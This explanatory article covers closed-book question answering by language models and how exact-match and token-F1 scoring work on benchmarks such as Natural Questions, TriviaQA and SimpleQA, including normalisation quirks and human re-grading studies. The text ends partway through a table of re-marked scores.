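# Closed-book factual question answering by language models: what exact-match scores measure

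## What is closed-book question answering?

Closed-book question answering tests which facts a language model can produce from its trained weights alone, without documents, a search engine or any other tool. The questions and answers are short and factual. The usual scoring rule, exact match (EM), counts an answer as correct only if, after some light clean-up of the text, it is identical to a gold answer, meaning a reference answer that the benchmark accepts. For example, the gold answer to "who plays red on orange is new black" is "kate mulgrew". T5, a language model from Google, scored zero on this question because it gave the actress's full name, "katherine kiernan maria mulgrew". A model's EM score is the share of questions on which its answer matches a gold answer.

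Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), who reported the Mulgrew case in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named the task after closed-book exams, in which students have to answer from memory. In open-book question answering, the model may use documents supplied by a person or retrieved by a search system. The easiest form is reading comprehension, where the model receives a passage that contains the answer and only has to find the right words. In closed-book question answering, the model has neither a passage nor a search system, so any correct answer, even a lucky guess, has to come from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Weights are also called parameters, so the facts a model can produce this way are called its parametric knowledge.

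Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The result is a base model, which only continues the text it receives. If that text is a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions. Most people only use post-trained models, which have had further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The text given to either kind of model is called the prompt. To get short answers from a base model, testers commonly put a few example questions with their answers, called demonstrations, before the real question, so that the most likely continuation is another short answer.

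### The T5 experiment

Researchers used to test which facts a language model had learned by having it fill in the blank in sentences such as "The theory of relativity was developed by ____". Roberts and colleagues wanted a test closer to practical use, so they asked T5 questions that people had written.

T5 had learned mainly by restoring stretches of text cut from web pages. Roberts and colleagues then fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on one narrow task. Given a question and a short label for the task, T5 learned to output the literal text of the answer. The researchers ignored the supporting documents that came with the question sets. In their illustration, T5 first fills gaps in a sentence about Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882 and is later asked when he was born. They scored the model on questions they had kept out of the fine-tuning.

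The obvious comparison was with systems that could look things up. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) had introduced one, ORQA, which searches more than 13 million blocks of Wikipedia text and copies its answer from one of them. Karpukhin and colleagues built a stronger one in 2020. The table gives the EM scores that Roberts and colleagues compiled, in per cent.

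| System | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA (development set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, 220 million parameters | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 |
| T5-Large, 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 28.7 |
| T5-3B, 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| T5-11B, 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 |
| T5-11B with extra practice on names and dates | 34.8 | 40.8 | 51.0 |
| ORQA, with retrieval (Lee and colleagues) | 33.3 | 36.4 | 47.1 |
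| Karpukhin and colleagues, with retrieval | 41.5 | 42.4 | 57.9 |

Every step up in size raised every score, though by very different amounts. From the smallest T5 to the largest, a fiftyfold increase, TriviaQA went up by 18.5 points and Natural Questions by less than 7. The plain 11-billion-parameter model was about level with ORQA on two of the three sets, and that with nothing to search. The newer retrieval system stayed ahead of every T5 in the table. (One further variant, which had trained only on unlabelled text before the same extra practice, edged past it on WebQuestions with 42.8.)

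Roberts and colleagues trained the same model for another 100,000 steps on Wikipedia sentences in which the gaps always fell on a name or a date, and its TriviaQA score rose from 42.3 to 51.0. A sister model trained on the same sentences with randomly placed gaps showed no significant improvement, so the placement of the gaps must have mattered. The extra training may have put more facts into the weights, or it may have made facts already there easier to retrieve. EM scores can't distinguish between these explanations, in this experiment or any other closed-book test.

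On TriviaQA, the plain 11-billion-parameter T5 model scored 50.1 on the official Wikipedia test questions, almost eight points more than on the development questions. Any quoted TriviaQA score for T5 therefore needs to specify which set of questions was used.

Later in 2020 OpenAI made the setting stricter with GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI did not fine-tune it on any of the question sets, and the prompt contained an instruction, some demonstrations, or both. T5 had been fine-tuned on as many as 79,000 questions from the same source as the test, so it could learn what a gold answer tends to look like, including its length, whether it includes a first name, and how it writes a date. GPT-3 could pick up these conventions only from what fitted into the prompt. It still beat T5's best score on TriviaQA, but scored lower than T5 on Natural Questions.

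### Where the questions come from

Two of the three question sets in the table began as tests of reading, and the third as a test of database look-up. None was built for models without documents, and each set's original purpose determined what its gold answers look like.

Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built *Natural Questions* from Google search queries. They took queries of eight words or more that several users had typed within a short period, and kept those that looked like questions and for which Google returned a Wikipedia page in its top five results. One of about 50 annotators then read the question and the page. If the page held an answer, the annotator marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer inside it where there was one. About a third of the items have a short answer made up of words from the page. The short answer to "what color was john wilkes booth's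 hair" is "jet-black", because that is the wording of the Wikipedia article on Booth. A model that answers "black" scores zero on exact match if "jet-black" is the only gold answer.

Closed-book tests use a reduced version, NQ-Open, introduced by Lee and colleagues. They removed the Wikipedia page and every question without a short answer. They also removed answers of more than five tokens (roughly, words), because longer ones tended to look like snippets of an article. A typical remaining question is what the "zip" in "zip code" stands for, with the gold answer "Zone Improvement Plan". Google does not release the official test questions, so Lee and colleagues tested on the original development set, of which 3,610 of 7,830 questions remained. Five annotators had worked on each of these, so a question can have several gold answers, and matching any one of them is enough. As Roberts and colleagues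 point out, a model that names only Ringo Starr when asked who the members of the Beatles are gets full marks.

Quiz writers wrote both the questions and the answers in *TriviaQA*, which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War, and the answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. Joshi and colleagues found supporting web pages or Wikipedia articles for 95,956 question-answer pairs and used them to make a reading test. They also released the unfiltered collection of 110,495 pairs. The closed-book version uses this larger collection, and its usual evaluation set has 11,313 questions.

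TriviaQA's answer key, meaning all the benchmark's gold answers and aliases, is more lenient than that of Natural Questions. In a sample of 200 TriviaQA answers, about 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles, and for such answers Joshi and colleagues also accept Wikipedia's aliases, the other names for the same person or thing. Numbers and free phrases have a single accepted answer. T5's version of Kate Mulgrew's name might have been marked correct if the question had been in TriviaQA.

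WebQuestions is the oldest and smallest of the three, with 2,032 test questions. *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs* (Berant, Chou and colleagues, 2013) introduced it for systems that turn a question into a query to Freebase, a large public database of facts. The questions came from Google Suggest, which proposes completions for half-typed searches, and the gold answers are the names of Freebase entries. For example, a model asked which airport is closer to downtown Houston has to produce "William P. Hobby Airport". *Information Extraction over Structured Data* (2014) describes the questions as all in lower case and sometimes misspelt, and uses "what is the name of justin bieber brother" as a worked example.

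Lee and colleagues pointed out that question sets also differ in whether the person asking already knew the answer. Google's users didn't know it, but quiz writers did, and they added hints that nobody looking for information would include, such as a film's year and genre. This difference mattered a good deal for retrieval. Keyword search was good enough on TriviaQA, but a learned search beat it by 6 to 19 points on the sets where the askers had not known the answer. It is less clear whether the hints help a model without documents. The smallest T5 model did worse on TriviaQA than on either of the other sets, and only the larger T5 models did better on it.

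Wei, Nguyen and colleagues judged in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) that these sets had become too easy for the best models. Their replacement, SimpleQA, has 4,326 questions, and OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) gives results for models without browsing access. OpenAI hired people to write the questions, each of which had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" would fail because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both correct, so the writer had to ask "which city" or "which company". A second person then answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed.

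SimpleQA also has a difficulty filter, which the older sets lack. Question writers could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. The resulting questions are obscure, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, answered 38.2% correctly. Such a filter could select questions that are hard only for the models used in it, so Wei and colleagues also tested models from Anthropic, which were not used in the filter. The best of those, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 28.9% correctly, though it declined to answer about a third of the questions, whereas GPT-4o almost always tried. The questions do seem to be hard in general. Instead of exact match, SimpleQA uses a grader model, a language model that compares each response with the gold answer and marks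 it as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, thought the SimpleQA set was repetitive and sometimes wrong. It had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The team, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, allowed only one question per source page (3,095 left) and removed near-duplicates (2,664 left). They then dropped questions whose sources restrict AI companies' use of their pages (1,855 left), balanced the topics and answer types (1,218 left), and removed questions on which the sources disagreed (1,073 left). A typical remaining question is where David Hibbett got his Bachelor of Arts degree, and the answer is the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

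This cleaning made the test easier, because no model can reliably match a wrong gold answer. Haas and colleagues therefore removed another 73 questions that all the leading models got right, leaving 1,000. When choosing earlier among questions from the same source, they had already preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. Because the set deliberately favours questions that models of 2024 and early 2025 got wrong, answering half of SimpleQA Verified correctly is not evidence that a model can produce half of all facts, or half of any natural collection of them. *Thomson* (2026), a model report from August 2026, still uses the set, again without tools or supporting text.

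### A rule made for copied answers

Exact match is older than closed-book testing. It comes from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a reading-comprehension set of 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid online workers read a paragraph, typed a question about it and highlighted the answer in the text. In one example, the paragraph explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", the question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the highlighted answer is "gravity". A system received the same paragraph and had to select its answer from the text. Rajpurkar and colleagues say part of the appeal was that such answers are easier to evaluate than free-form ones. Comparing the gold answer and the system's answer letter by letter makes sense when both are copied from the same paragraph.

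Even when people selected answers from the same paragraph, close to a quarter of their answers failed exact match. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two further human answers for every question in the development and test sets, then scored one person's answer against the others as if a system had given it. People reached 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

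Later researchers applied the same rule to new question sets, which kept scores comparable. Joshi and colleagues adopted SQuAD's metrics for TriviaQA. Lee and colleagues used exact match for all five of their open sets, following the evaluation scripts of DrQA, an earlier system that searched Wikipedia and copied its answers from the text. Roberts and colleagues applied the same comparison to T5, which had no page to copy from and generated its answers freely. They wrote that the benchmarks and the exact-match score assume a model that extracts its answers from an external source. They suspected that many correct answers were being marked wrong, so they checked 150 of T5's rejected answers by hand, including one that gave Kate Mulgrew's full name.

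## How is an answer marked right or wrong?

A short program marks the answers, so anyone with the model's outputs and the answer key can run it again and get the same score. People make the judgement calls beforehand, when they decide how to pose the question, where the model's answer ends, and which differences in writing to ignore. Research groups decide these things differently but mostly call the result "exact match".

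### From prompt to short answer

*LLaMA* (2023), the report on Meta's first LLaMA base models, describes a typical procedure. The prompt opens with the line "Answer these questions:", followed by the demonstrations, with "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer. The real question comes last, followed by a bare "A:" for the model to continue. In a one-shot example (k-shot means k demonstrations), the demonstration question is who sang "Who Wants to Be a Millionaire" in *High Society*, and its answer is Frank Sinatra. The model then has to name the author of *The Origin of Species*.

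Prompts can contain formatting errors. A toolkit listed on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a TriviaQA prompt containing the question "Who was the man behind The Chipmunks??", presumably because a template adds a question mark to questions that already have one.

The model continues the prompt one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding method picks one. LLaMA's testers used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) also uses deterministic decoding for its exact-match scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. If tokens are instead drawn at random according to their probabilities, the score changes a little from run to run. With greedy decoding, the score doesn't reflect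 how close the model came to giving a different answer. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 51% and "Lyon" 49%, the output is always "Paris", and the score is the same as if the model had been certain.

After a base model answers "Charles Darwin", it will most likely continue with a line break and another question, because the prompt consists of questions and answers. Testers therefore need an extraction rule to get the short answer out of the output. LLaMA's testers describe theirs as "stopping at the first line break, final dot or comma".

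Cutting an answer at the first comma can make a correct answer score zero. "Washington, D.C." becomes "Washington", which no longer matches the gold answer "Washington, D.C." unless the answer key also lists "Washington" as an alias. (The wording could also mean that only a comma at the very end of the answer is removed.) The rule in *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023), which tested a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on TriviaQA with 32 demonstrations, is unambiguous. It keeps only the text before the first line break, comma or period. Later steps can't restore the missing text, so "J. K. Rowling" is reduced to "J", "St. Louis" to "St", and "1,000" to "1".

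Cutting can also cause a wrong answer to be marked right. Suppose the question is which US state Microsoft has its headquarters in, and the model answers "Washington, D.C.". The cut leaves "Washington", which is marked correct.

A user on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, found a model's answer that was cut off too early on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model had to average three typing speeds. It added them up and wrote that it would now "divide by 3:", but the output ended there because the colon was on the list of strings that stop generation. Without the cut, the same model reached the correct answer of 52 words per minute.

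Post-trained models cause a different difficulty because they tend to answer in sentences. The reply "Kate Mulgrew plays Red" is correct but fails exact match against "kate mulgrew". Testers can get around this by prescribing a format. According to the documentation page *Trivia QA*, the TriviaQA task in the testing toolkit EvalScope tells the model to end with a line that begins "ANSWER:" so that a program can find the answer. (This task gives the model a passage to read, so it is open-book, but the same instruction would work without one.) A model that ignores the format then loses marks for that. *Common Pitfalls*, a page in the documentation of EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, warns users with unexpected scores that an extraction step may not fit their model's output.

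### Two ways to clean up the text

The next step is normalisation, which removes differences that shouldn't count. The best-known normaliser comes from SQuAD, the reading test that introduced exact match, and Hugging Face hosts a copy of the *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*. It does four things, in this order:

1. It turns all letters into lower case.
2. It deletes every ASCII punctuation mark, meaning the 32 marks and symbols on a standard American keyboard.
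3. It replaces "a", "an" and "the" with a space wherever they stand as separate words.
4. It reduces every run of spaces or line breaks to a single space and trims the ends.

"*The Guns of Navarone!*" becomes "guns of navarone". The order of the steps matters. Removing punctuation before articles turns "U.S.A." into "usa". If articles were removed first, the last "A", standing alone between two dots, would count as an article, and the result would be "us".

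TriviaQA has its own normaliser. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, includes a copy in its *Official evaluation script for v1.0 of the TriviaQA dataset*. The normaliser first turns underscores into spaces, then follows the same steps as SQuAD's in the same order, but it replaces each punctuation mark with a space instead of deleting it. Its list of marks is also a little longer and includes curly single quotation marks, which word processors put in names such as O’Brien. The table shows the results of running ten pairs of answers through both programs.

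| Model's answer | Gold answer | SQuAD normaliser | TriviaQA normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| s block | s-block | "s block", "sblock": no match | "s block" twice: match |
| C. S. Lewis | C.S. Lewis | "c s lewis", "cs lewis": no match | "c s lewis" twice: match |
| O'Brien (straight) | O’Brien (curly) | "obrien", "o’brien": no match | "o brien" twice: match |
| 1000 | 1,000 | "1000" twice: match | "1000", "1 000": no match |
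| USA | U.S.A. | "usa" twice: match | "usa", "u s": no match |
| Beyonce | Beyoncé | no match | no match |
| second | 2nd | no match | no match |
| 35 | 3.5 | "35" twice: false match | "35", "3 5": no match |
| 5 | -5 | "5" twice: false match | "5" twice: false match |
| vitamin | Vitamin A | "vitamin" twice: false match | "vitamin" twice: false match |

SQuAD's normaliser handles numbers and abbreviations better, while TriviaQA's is better with hyphens and initials. For example, the gold answer in Natural Questions for the colour of John Wilkes Booth's hair is "jet-black". A model that answers "jet black" is marked wrong under SQuAD's rules and right under TriviaQA's.

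TriviaQA's program replaces the dots in "U.S.A." with spaces and then removes the final "a" as an article, which leaves the "u s" in the table. "U.S.A." therefore matches "U.S." by accident, but neither matches "USA". Both programs also remove the initials from "A. A. Milne" as articles, so "Milne" alone is marked correct. But SQuAD's program turns "A.A. Milne", without the space between the initials, into "aa milne", which doesn't match "A. A. Milne".

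Most of the false matches occur because the rules remove symbols that carry meaning, such as the minus sign or decimal point in a number. Both sets of rules reduce "C", "C++" and "C#" to "c", although these are three different programming languages. They also remove the dollar sign, so "$5" matches "5", but they keep the pound sign because it isn't in ASCII, so "£5" does not match "5". The name of the English rock band The The consists of two articles, so the rules remove all of it, and an output of a single question mark would match it.

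Both programs leave characters outside the list unchanged. A song title in curly double quotation marks therefore fails against the same title without them, and "1939–45", written with an en dash (the longer dash used in typeset year ranges), fails against "1939-45", written with a hyphen. Even "Beyoncé" can fail against "Beyoncé", because computers can store the last letter either as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two look identical on screen. *You Only Need One Model for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) describes a variant that applies Unicode normalisation, which can bring such pairs into the same form, and also removes spaces. If it removes all of them, "s-block" and "s block" match too.

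Neither program uses any knowledge of language or the world, so the answer key has to list equivalent forms, such as "2nd" and "second", or "4 July 1776" and "July 4, 1776".

### The exact-match formula

The program normalises the gold answers too, compares the model's answer with each of them, and keeps the best result. The last step is to average over all questions:

$$\mathrm{EM} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{g \in G_i}\;\mathbf{1}\big[\,n(a_i) = n(g)\,\big]$$

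Here *N* is the number of questions, *a<sub>i</sub>* is the answer extracted for question *i*, *G<sub>i</sub>* is its set of gold answers, and *n* is the normaliser. The bold 1 is a function that returns 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. For example, a model that matches a gold answer on 1,083 of the 3,610 questions in NQ-Open has an EM score of 30.0.

Because the formula takes the maximum score across the gold answers, each additional gold answer gives the model another chance to match. *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2020) reports an average of 13.7 gold answers per question in TriviaQA and 1.2 in Natural Questions. TriviaQA's script uses a ready-made list of normalised aliases for each question, plus any answers that people have added.

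In both scripts, a question left unanswered scores zero and still counts towards *N*. Abstaining also scores zero. If a model outputs "I don't know", SQuAD's script normalises it to "i dont know", which matches none of the gold answers. A wrong guess scores zero too, so guessing instead of abstaining can raise a model's score but never lower it.

### Partial credit with token F1

Both scripts also report token F1. To compute it, the program splits the normalised answer and the normalised gold answer at the spaces and counts the words they have in common. Precision is the share of the model's words that also appear in the gold answer, and recall is the share of the gold answer's words that also appear in the model's. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either of them is low:

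$$P = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the answer}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the gold answer}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

T5's answer "katherine kiernan maria mulgrew" shares only the word "mulgrew" with the gold answer "kate mulgrew". That is one of the model's four words, so precision is 1/4, and one of the gold answer's two words, so recall is 1/2. F1 is (2 × 1/4 × 1/2) ÷ (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3. If no words are shared, F1 is zero. A repeated word counts as shared only as many times as it appears in both answers, so "New York, New York" against "New York" has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2/3. When a question has several gold answers, the program again keeps the highest F1. It then averages the scores over all the questions.

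T5 had named the right actress but scored only 1/3. "Kate Winslet", a different person, would score 1/2, since precision and recall are both 1/2. A wrong answer can score much higher. If the gold answer is "George H. W. Bush" and the model answers "George W. Bush", all three of the model's words are in the gold answer and only the "H" is missing. Precision is 1 and recall is 3/4, so the wrong president gets an F1 of 6/7, or about 0.86.

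F1 helps when only the word order differs. Under SQuAD's rules, "4 July 1776" gets an F1 of 1 against "July 4, 1776", but an exact-match score of 0. F1 is unreliable for paraphrases. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues, 2024) discusses a question from Natural Questions about who lives in the imperial palace in Tokyo. The gold answer is "the Imperial Family". Another valid answer, "the Emperor and their family", shares one word with it and gets an F1 of 1/3, while "The Emperor of Japan" shares none and gets 0.

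F1 measures overlap in wording, so a score of 0.5 on a single question does not mean that the answer is half right. Most short factual answers can't be half right. An average F1 of 50 out of 100 could come from a model that answers half the questions perfectly and shares no words with the reference answer on the rest, or from one that gets about half the words right on every question but never gives a correct answer.

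### Looser and stricter rules

In fmeval, Amazon's open-source library for testing language models, "exact match" means a comparison with no clean-up. SQuAD's exact match is closer to fmeval's "quasi-exact match", a name taken from the HELM testing framework, which removes articles and punctuation before comparing. Exact-match scores from fmeval and from SQuAD's script therefore follow different rules, and fmeval's is stricter.

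The Python library DSPy has a function called *answer_exact_match* that can also accept partial matches. Its threshold is normally 1.0, which means ordinary exact match, so "The Eiffel Tower" matches "Eiffel Tower". If the user lowers the threshold, the function accepts any answer whose token F1 is at least that high. At 0.5, it accepts "Kate Winslet" when the correct answer is "Kate Mulgrew".

Containment match is the most common of the looser rules. It accepts an output if a gold answer appears anywhere inside it, so it can mark full-sentence answers without a rule for extracting the answer first. "Kate Mulgrew plays Red" passes because it contains "kate mulgrew". T5's "katherine kiernan maria mulgrew" would still fail, because it doesn't contain "kate". *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (2025) defines both exact match and a measure it calls accuracy,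 which is containment match for TriviaQA, NQ-Open and a third question set, PopQA.

The looser rule has its own false matches. An output that names several candidates passes if one of them is right, and so does "It was not Paris" when the gold answer is "Paris". Many programs check only whether the gold answer's characters occur somewhere in the output, so "Nigeria" passes when the gold answer is "Niger", and any output that mentions 1995 passes when the gold answer is "5". Chance matches are more likely when the gold answer is short or the output is long.

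In a case study, Schwöbel and colleagues tested seven anonymized models on 100 questions from each of three sets, including Natural Questions and TriviaQA. One of their measures was word recall, which is similar to containment and gives full marks if every word of the gold answer appears somewhere in the output. Three of the models would have looked good on recall alone, but they did much worse on all the other measures. When the researchers read the outputs, they found answers that a person would probably have rejected.

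It is not always clear which rule a paper used. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, report scores under the label "str-em", which they explain as normalised exact string match. Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter post-trained model, gets 69.1 on TriviaQA and 39.1 on Natural Questions without documents. But their own decoding method lets the model finish its first sentence, and a full sentence would hardly ever be identical to a gold answer of a few words. Other researchers use the same label for containment match, which may well be what it means here, but a reader would have to check the code to be sure.

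### What a testing toolkit adds

Many researchers now use a general toolkit instead of the original scripts, because it can test a model on hundreds of question sets in the same way. In one such toolkit, lm-evaluation-harness, each test has a configuration file with the prompt, any extraction step and the scoring rule. According to *Scoring & Metrics*, part of its documentation, the harness filters each output, which is where extraction takes place, and then scores it against the gold answers. If the model answered each question more than once, the harness reduces the scores to one per question. Finally, it averages over the questions.

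The documentation includes an example with two extraction rules for the same outputs. The first, "strict-match", extracts the number after the words "The answer is". The second, "flexible-match", takes the whole output and ignores capitalization. If the gold answer is 52 and the model writes "The answer is 52", the answer passes under the strict rule but fails under the flexible rule, which compares the entire sentence with "52". If the model writes only "52", the answer fails under the strict rule and passes under the flexible one.

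The harness compares answers using a small program from Hugging Face, as the code in lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics* shows. If a question has several gold answers, matching one is enough, as in the older scripts. Unlike those scripts, Hugging Face's *Exact Match metric* does not normalise answers unless the test's author turns on each kind of normalisation, so by default "Kate Mulgrew" does not match "kate mulgrew".

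The author can tell the program to ignore capitals, punctuation or digits, and can list patterns to delete. There is no switch for articles, so these have to go on the list of patterns. The program deletes the patterns before it changes anything to lower case, which is easy to get wrong. Hugging Face's own documentation demonstrates this with four pairs of strings:

| Model's answer | Gold answer | All switches off | Delete "the " and "yell", ignore capitals and punctuation | Also delete "YELL" | Also ignore digits |
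|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat? | the cat | no match | match | match | match |
| theater | theater | match | match | match | match |
| yelling | YELLING | no match | no match | match | match |
| agent | agent007 | no match | no match | no match | match |
| **Score** | | **0.25** | **0.50** | **0.75** | **1.00** |

In the third row, the scorer removes the pattern "yell" before it lowercases the text, so the model's "yelling" becomes "ing" while the capitalized gold answer becomes "yelling". An author who lists "the " but forgets "The " would have the same problem with every answer that starts with a capitalized article. The score rises from 25% to 100% depending on the settings, though the four outputs stay the same. On questions whose answers are years, the option to ignore digits would delete both "1961" and "1962" entirely, so any year would match any other.

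When set to ignore punctuation, this program deletes ASCII punctuation marks, as SQuAD's does. A test that uses it for TriviaQA therefore departs from TriviaQA's own rules, so "1,000" now matches "1000" and "s-block" no longer matches "s block". The program also lacks the last step of both older normalisers, which removes extra spaces. Deleting the "&" from "rock & roll" leaves two spaces, so the result doesn't match "rock roll", although it would with either older script.

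When a model answers each question several times, the harness by default scores only the first answer. An author can instead average the scores of all the answers or use pass@k, which estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@k can be far higher than the score from a single attempt because only one of the k answers has to be right.

These settings can change over time. Test authors should raise a test's version number after any change that breaks compatibility, according to lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Configuration Reference*. A score from the harness is therefore fully specified only if it includes the version number.

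### Languages other than English

SQuAD's normaliser removes English articles but not those of other languages. "The Guardian" therefore matches "Guardian", but "El País" doesn't match "País", because "el" isn't on the normaliser's list. It also deletes foreign words that are spelled like English articles. In German, "an" is a preposition, so "Frankfurt an der Oder" becomes "frankfurt der oder".

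A separate list of articles for each language would fix part of this. Russian has no articles, so its list would be empty. In Swedish, the definite article is usually an ending ("bok" is a book and "boken" is the book), so a program that deletes whole words can't remove it. The program would have to separate the article from the noun, which is difficult because many Swedish nouns end in "-en" even without an article.

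Punctuation removal and token F1 are also biased toward English. The ASCII punctuation list does not include the Chinese full stop or the Spanish opening question mark. Chinese and Japanese are normally written without spaces between words, so splitting the text at spaces turns a whole answer into one word. Token F1 then gives either full marks or zero, like EM.

Speech-recognition tests have a similar problem, because they must compare transcripts with reference texts in many languages. The code of a speech-recognition leaderboard on Hugging Face contains a multilingual normaliser that leaves articles in place. It lowercases letters, removes anything in brackets, and deletes punctuation from any script, including the Chinese full stop. By default it also strips accents, so "Beyoncé" would match "Beyonce", and the Spanish word "papá" (dad) would match "papa" (potato).

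## How often does exact match misjudge an answer?

The only way to find out how often exact match is wrong is to have people grade the same answers. Several research groups have done this since 2020, and nearly all found that exact match had rejected many correct answers, though the share varies widely between models.

### T5's rejected answers

Roberts and colleagues examined 150 of T5's answers to Natural Questions that had failed exact match and judged 93 of them wrong. For example, when asked what the Ghost of Christmas Present sprinkles from his torch, T5 answered "confetti" instead of "warmth". Another 20 answers differed from the gold answer only in phrasing, such as "April 15th" for "April 15" or Kate Mulgrew's full name. A further 20 were correct but missing from the answer key. For example, the key's only answer to "where does the us launch space shuttles from" is "florida", but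 T5 answered with a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center. The last 17 questions had no definite answer as written. For instance, the key lists Karen Bradley as Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, but T5 answered with her predecessor, James Brokenshire, which would have been correct a little earlier.

These counts allow a rough correction of T5's score. The best T5 variant had an EM score of 35.2 on Natural Questions, so 64.8 of every 100 answers failed. If 40 in 150 of those were in fact correct, that adds 17.3 points and gives 52.5. Roberts and colleagues also took out the unanswerable questions, 17 in 150 of the failures, which leaves about 92.7 questions of every 100:

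$$\frac{35.2 + 64.8 \times \frac{40}{150}}{100 - 64.8 \times \frac{17}{150}} = \frac{52.5}{92.7} \approx 56.6\%$$

The paper's own estimate is 57.8. This arithmetic gives 57.8 only with a starting score of about 36.8, which is higher than any T5 score the paper reports for this question set, so the estimate may be based on a different run. The difference is small compared with the correction. The sample contained only rejected answers, so it couldn't be used to identify unanswerable questions on which T5 happened to match the key. Removing those too would lower the estimate slightly.

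The acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that a scoring method marks correct. For T5, exact match had an acceptance rate of 35.2 out of 52.5, or about 67%, so it missed about a third of the correct answers.

### Re-marking whole systems

A correction for one model doesn't show whether exact match misjudges different models' answers equally often. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest whose organisers had the data to check this. Teams built systems to answer Google queries within a size limit, which in one track was 500 mebibytes for the entire program. The test used new questions that Google had collected in the same way as Natural Questions. All eight leading systems looked up information in a stored collection of text or of ready-made questions and answers, so the test was open-book, but the organisers used the usual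 exact-match rule.

Three people rated each answer. They worked out what the question meant, with a web search if necessary, and then rated the answer definitely correct, possibly correct (right on some reading of the question) or definitely incorrect. Each answer got the rating that at least two of them chose. The last column of the table divides the exact-match (EM) score by the "definitely correct" score. This gives the share of definitely correct answers that exact match accepted, assuming it accepted no wrong ones.

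| System | EM | Definitely correct | At least possibly correct | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS UnitedQA | 54.0 | 65.8 | 78.1 | 82% |
| FB Hybrid | 53.9 | 67.4 | 79.9 | 80% |
| FB system | 53.3 | 65.2 | 76.1 | 82% |
| Soseki | 50.2 | 62.0 | 73.8 | 81% |
| R2-D2 | 47.3 | 59.0 | 70.3 | 80% |
| UCLNLP-FB | 33.4 | 39.4 | 47.4 | 85% |
| NAVER RDR | 32.1 | 42.2 | 55.0 | 76% |
| UCLNLP-FB, small version | 26.8 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 83% |

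Most of the acceptance rates are close together, and the human ranking matches the automatic one except for two pairs of systems. FB Hybrid overtook MS UnitedQA, which had led it by only a tenth of a point on exact match. In the 500-mebibyte track, UCLNLP-FB won on exact match, but NAVER RDR came out almost three points ahead when people judged the answers. UCLNLP-FB answers a question by finding the most similar one in a database and returning the stored answer. The database includes the questions and answers of Natural Questions, so UCLNLP-FB's answers probably look more like gold answers than NAVER's do.

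By 2023, some language models wrote their answers freely, and the differences became much larger. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 systems on 301 random questions from NQ-Open. Ten searched Wikipedia. The other two were the same closed-book model, OpenAI's InstructGPT (a post-trained descendant of GPT-3), run with and without demonstrations in its prompt. The systems produced 1,490 different question-answer pairs. Two of the researchers, who could use a search engine, marked each pair without knowing which system it came from or whether the answer was in the key. A third person decided the 202 pairs on which they disagreed. Every accepted answer went into the answer key, and the program scored all the systems again.

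| System | EM | After human marking | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 | 78% |
| EviGen | 51.8 | 67.1 | 77% |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 71.4 | 74% |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 73.1 | 73% |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 73.1 | 69% |
| InstructGPT, 64 demonstrations | 33.9 | 75.8 | 45% |

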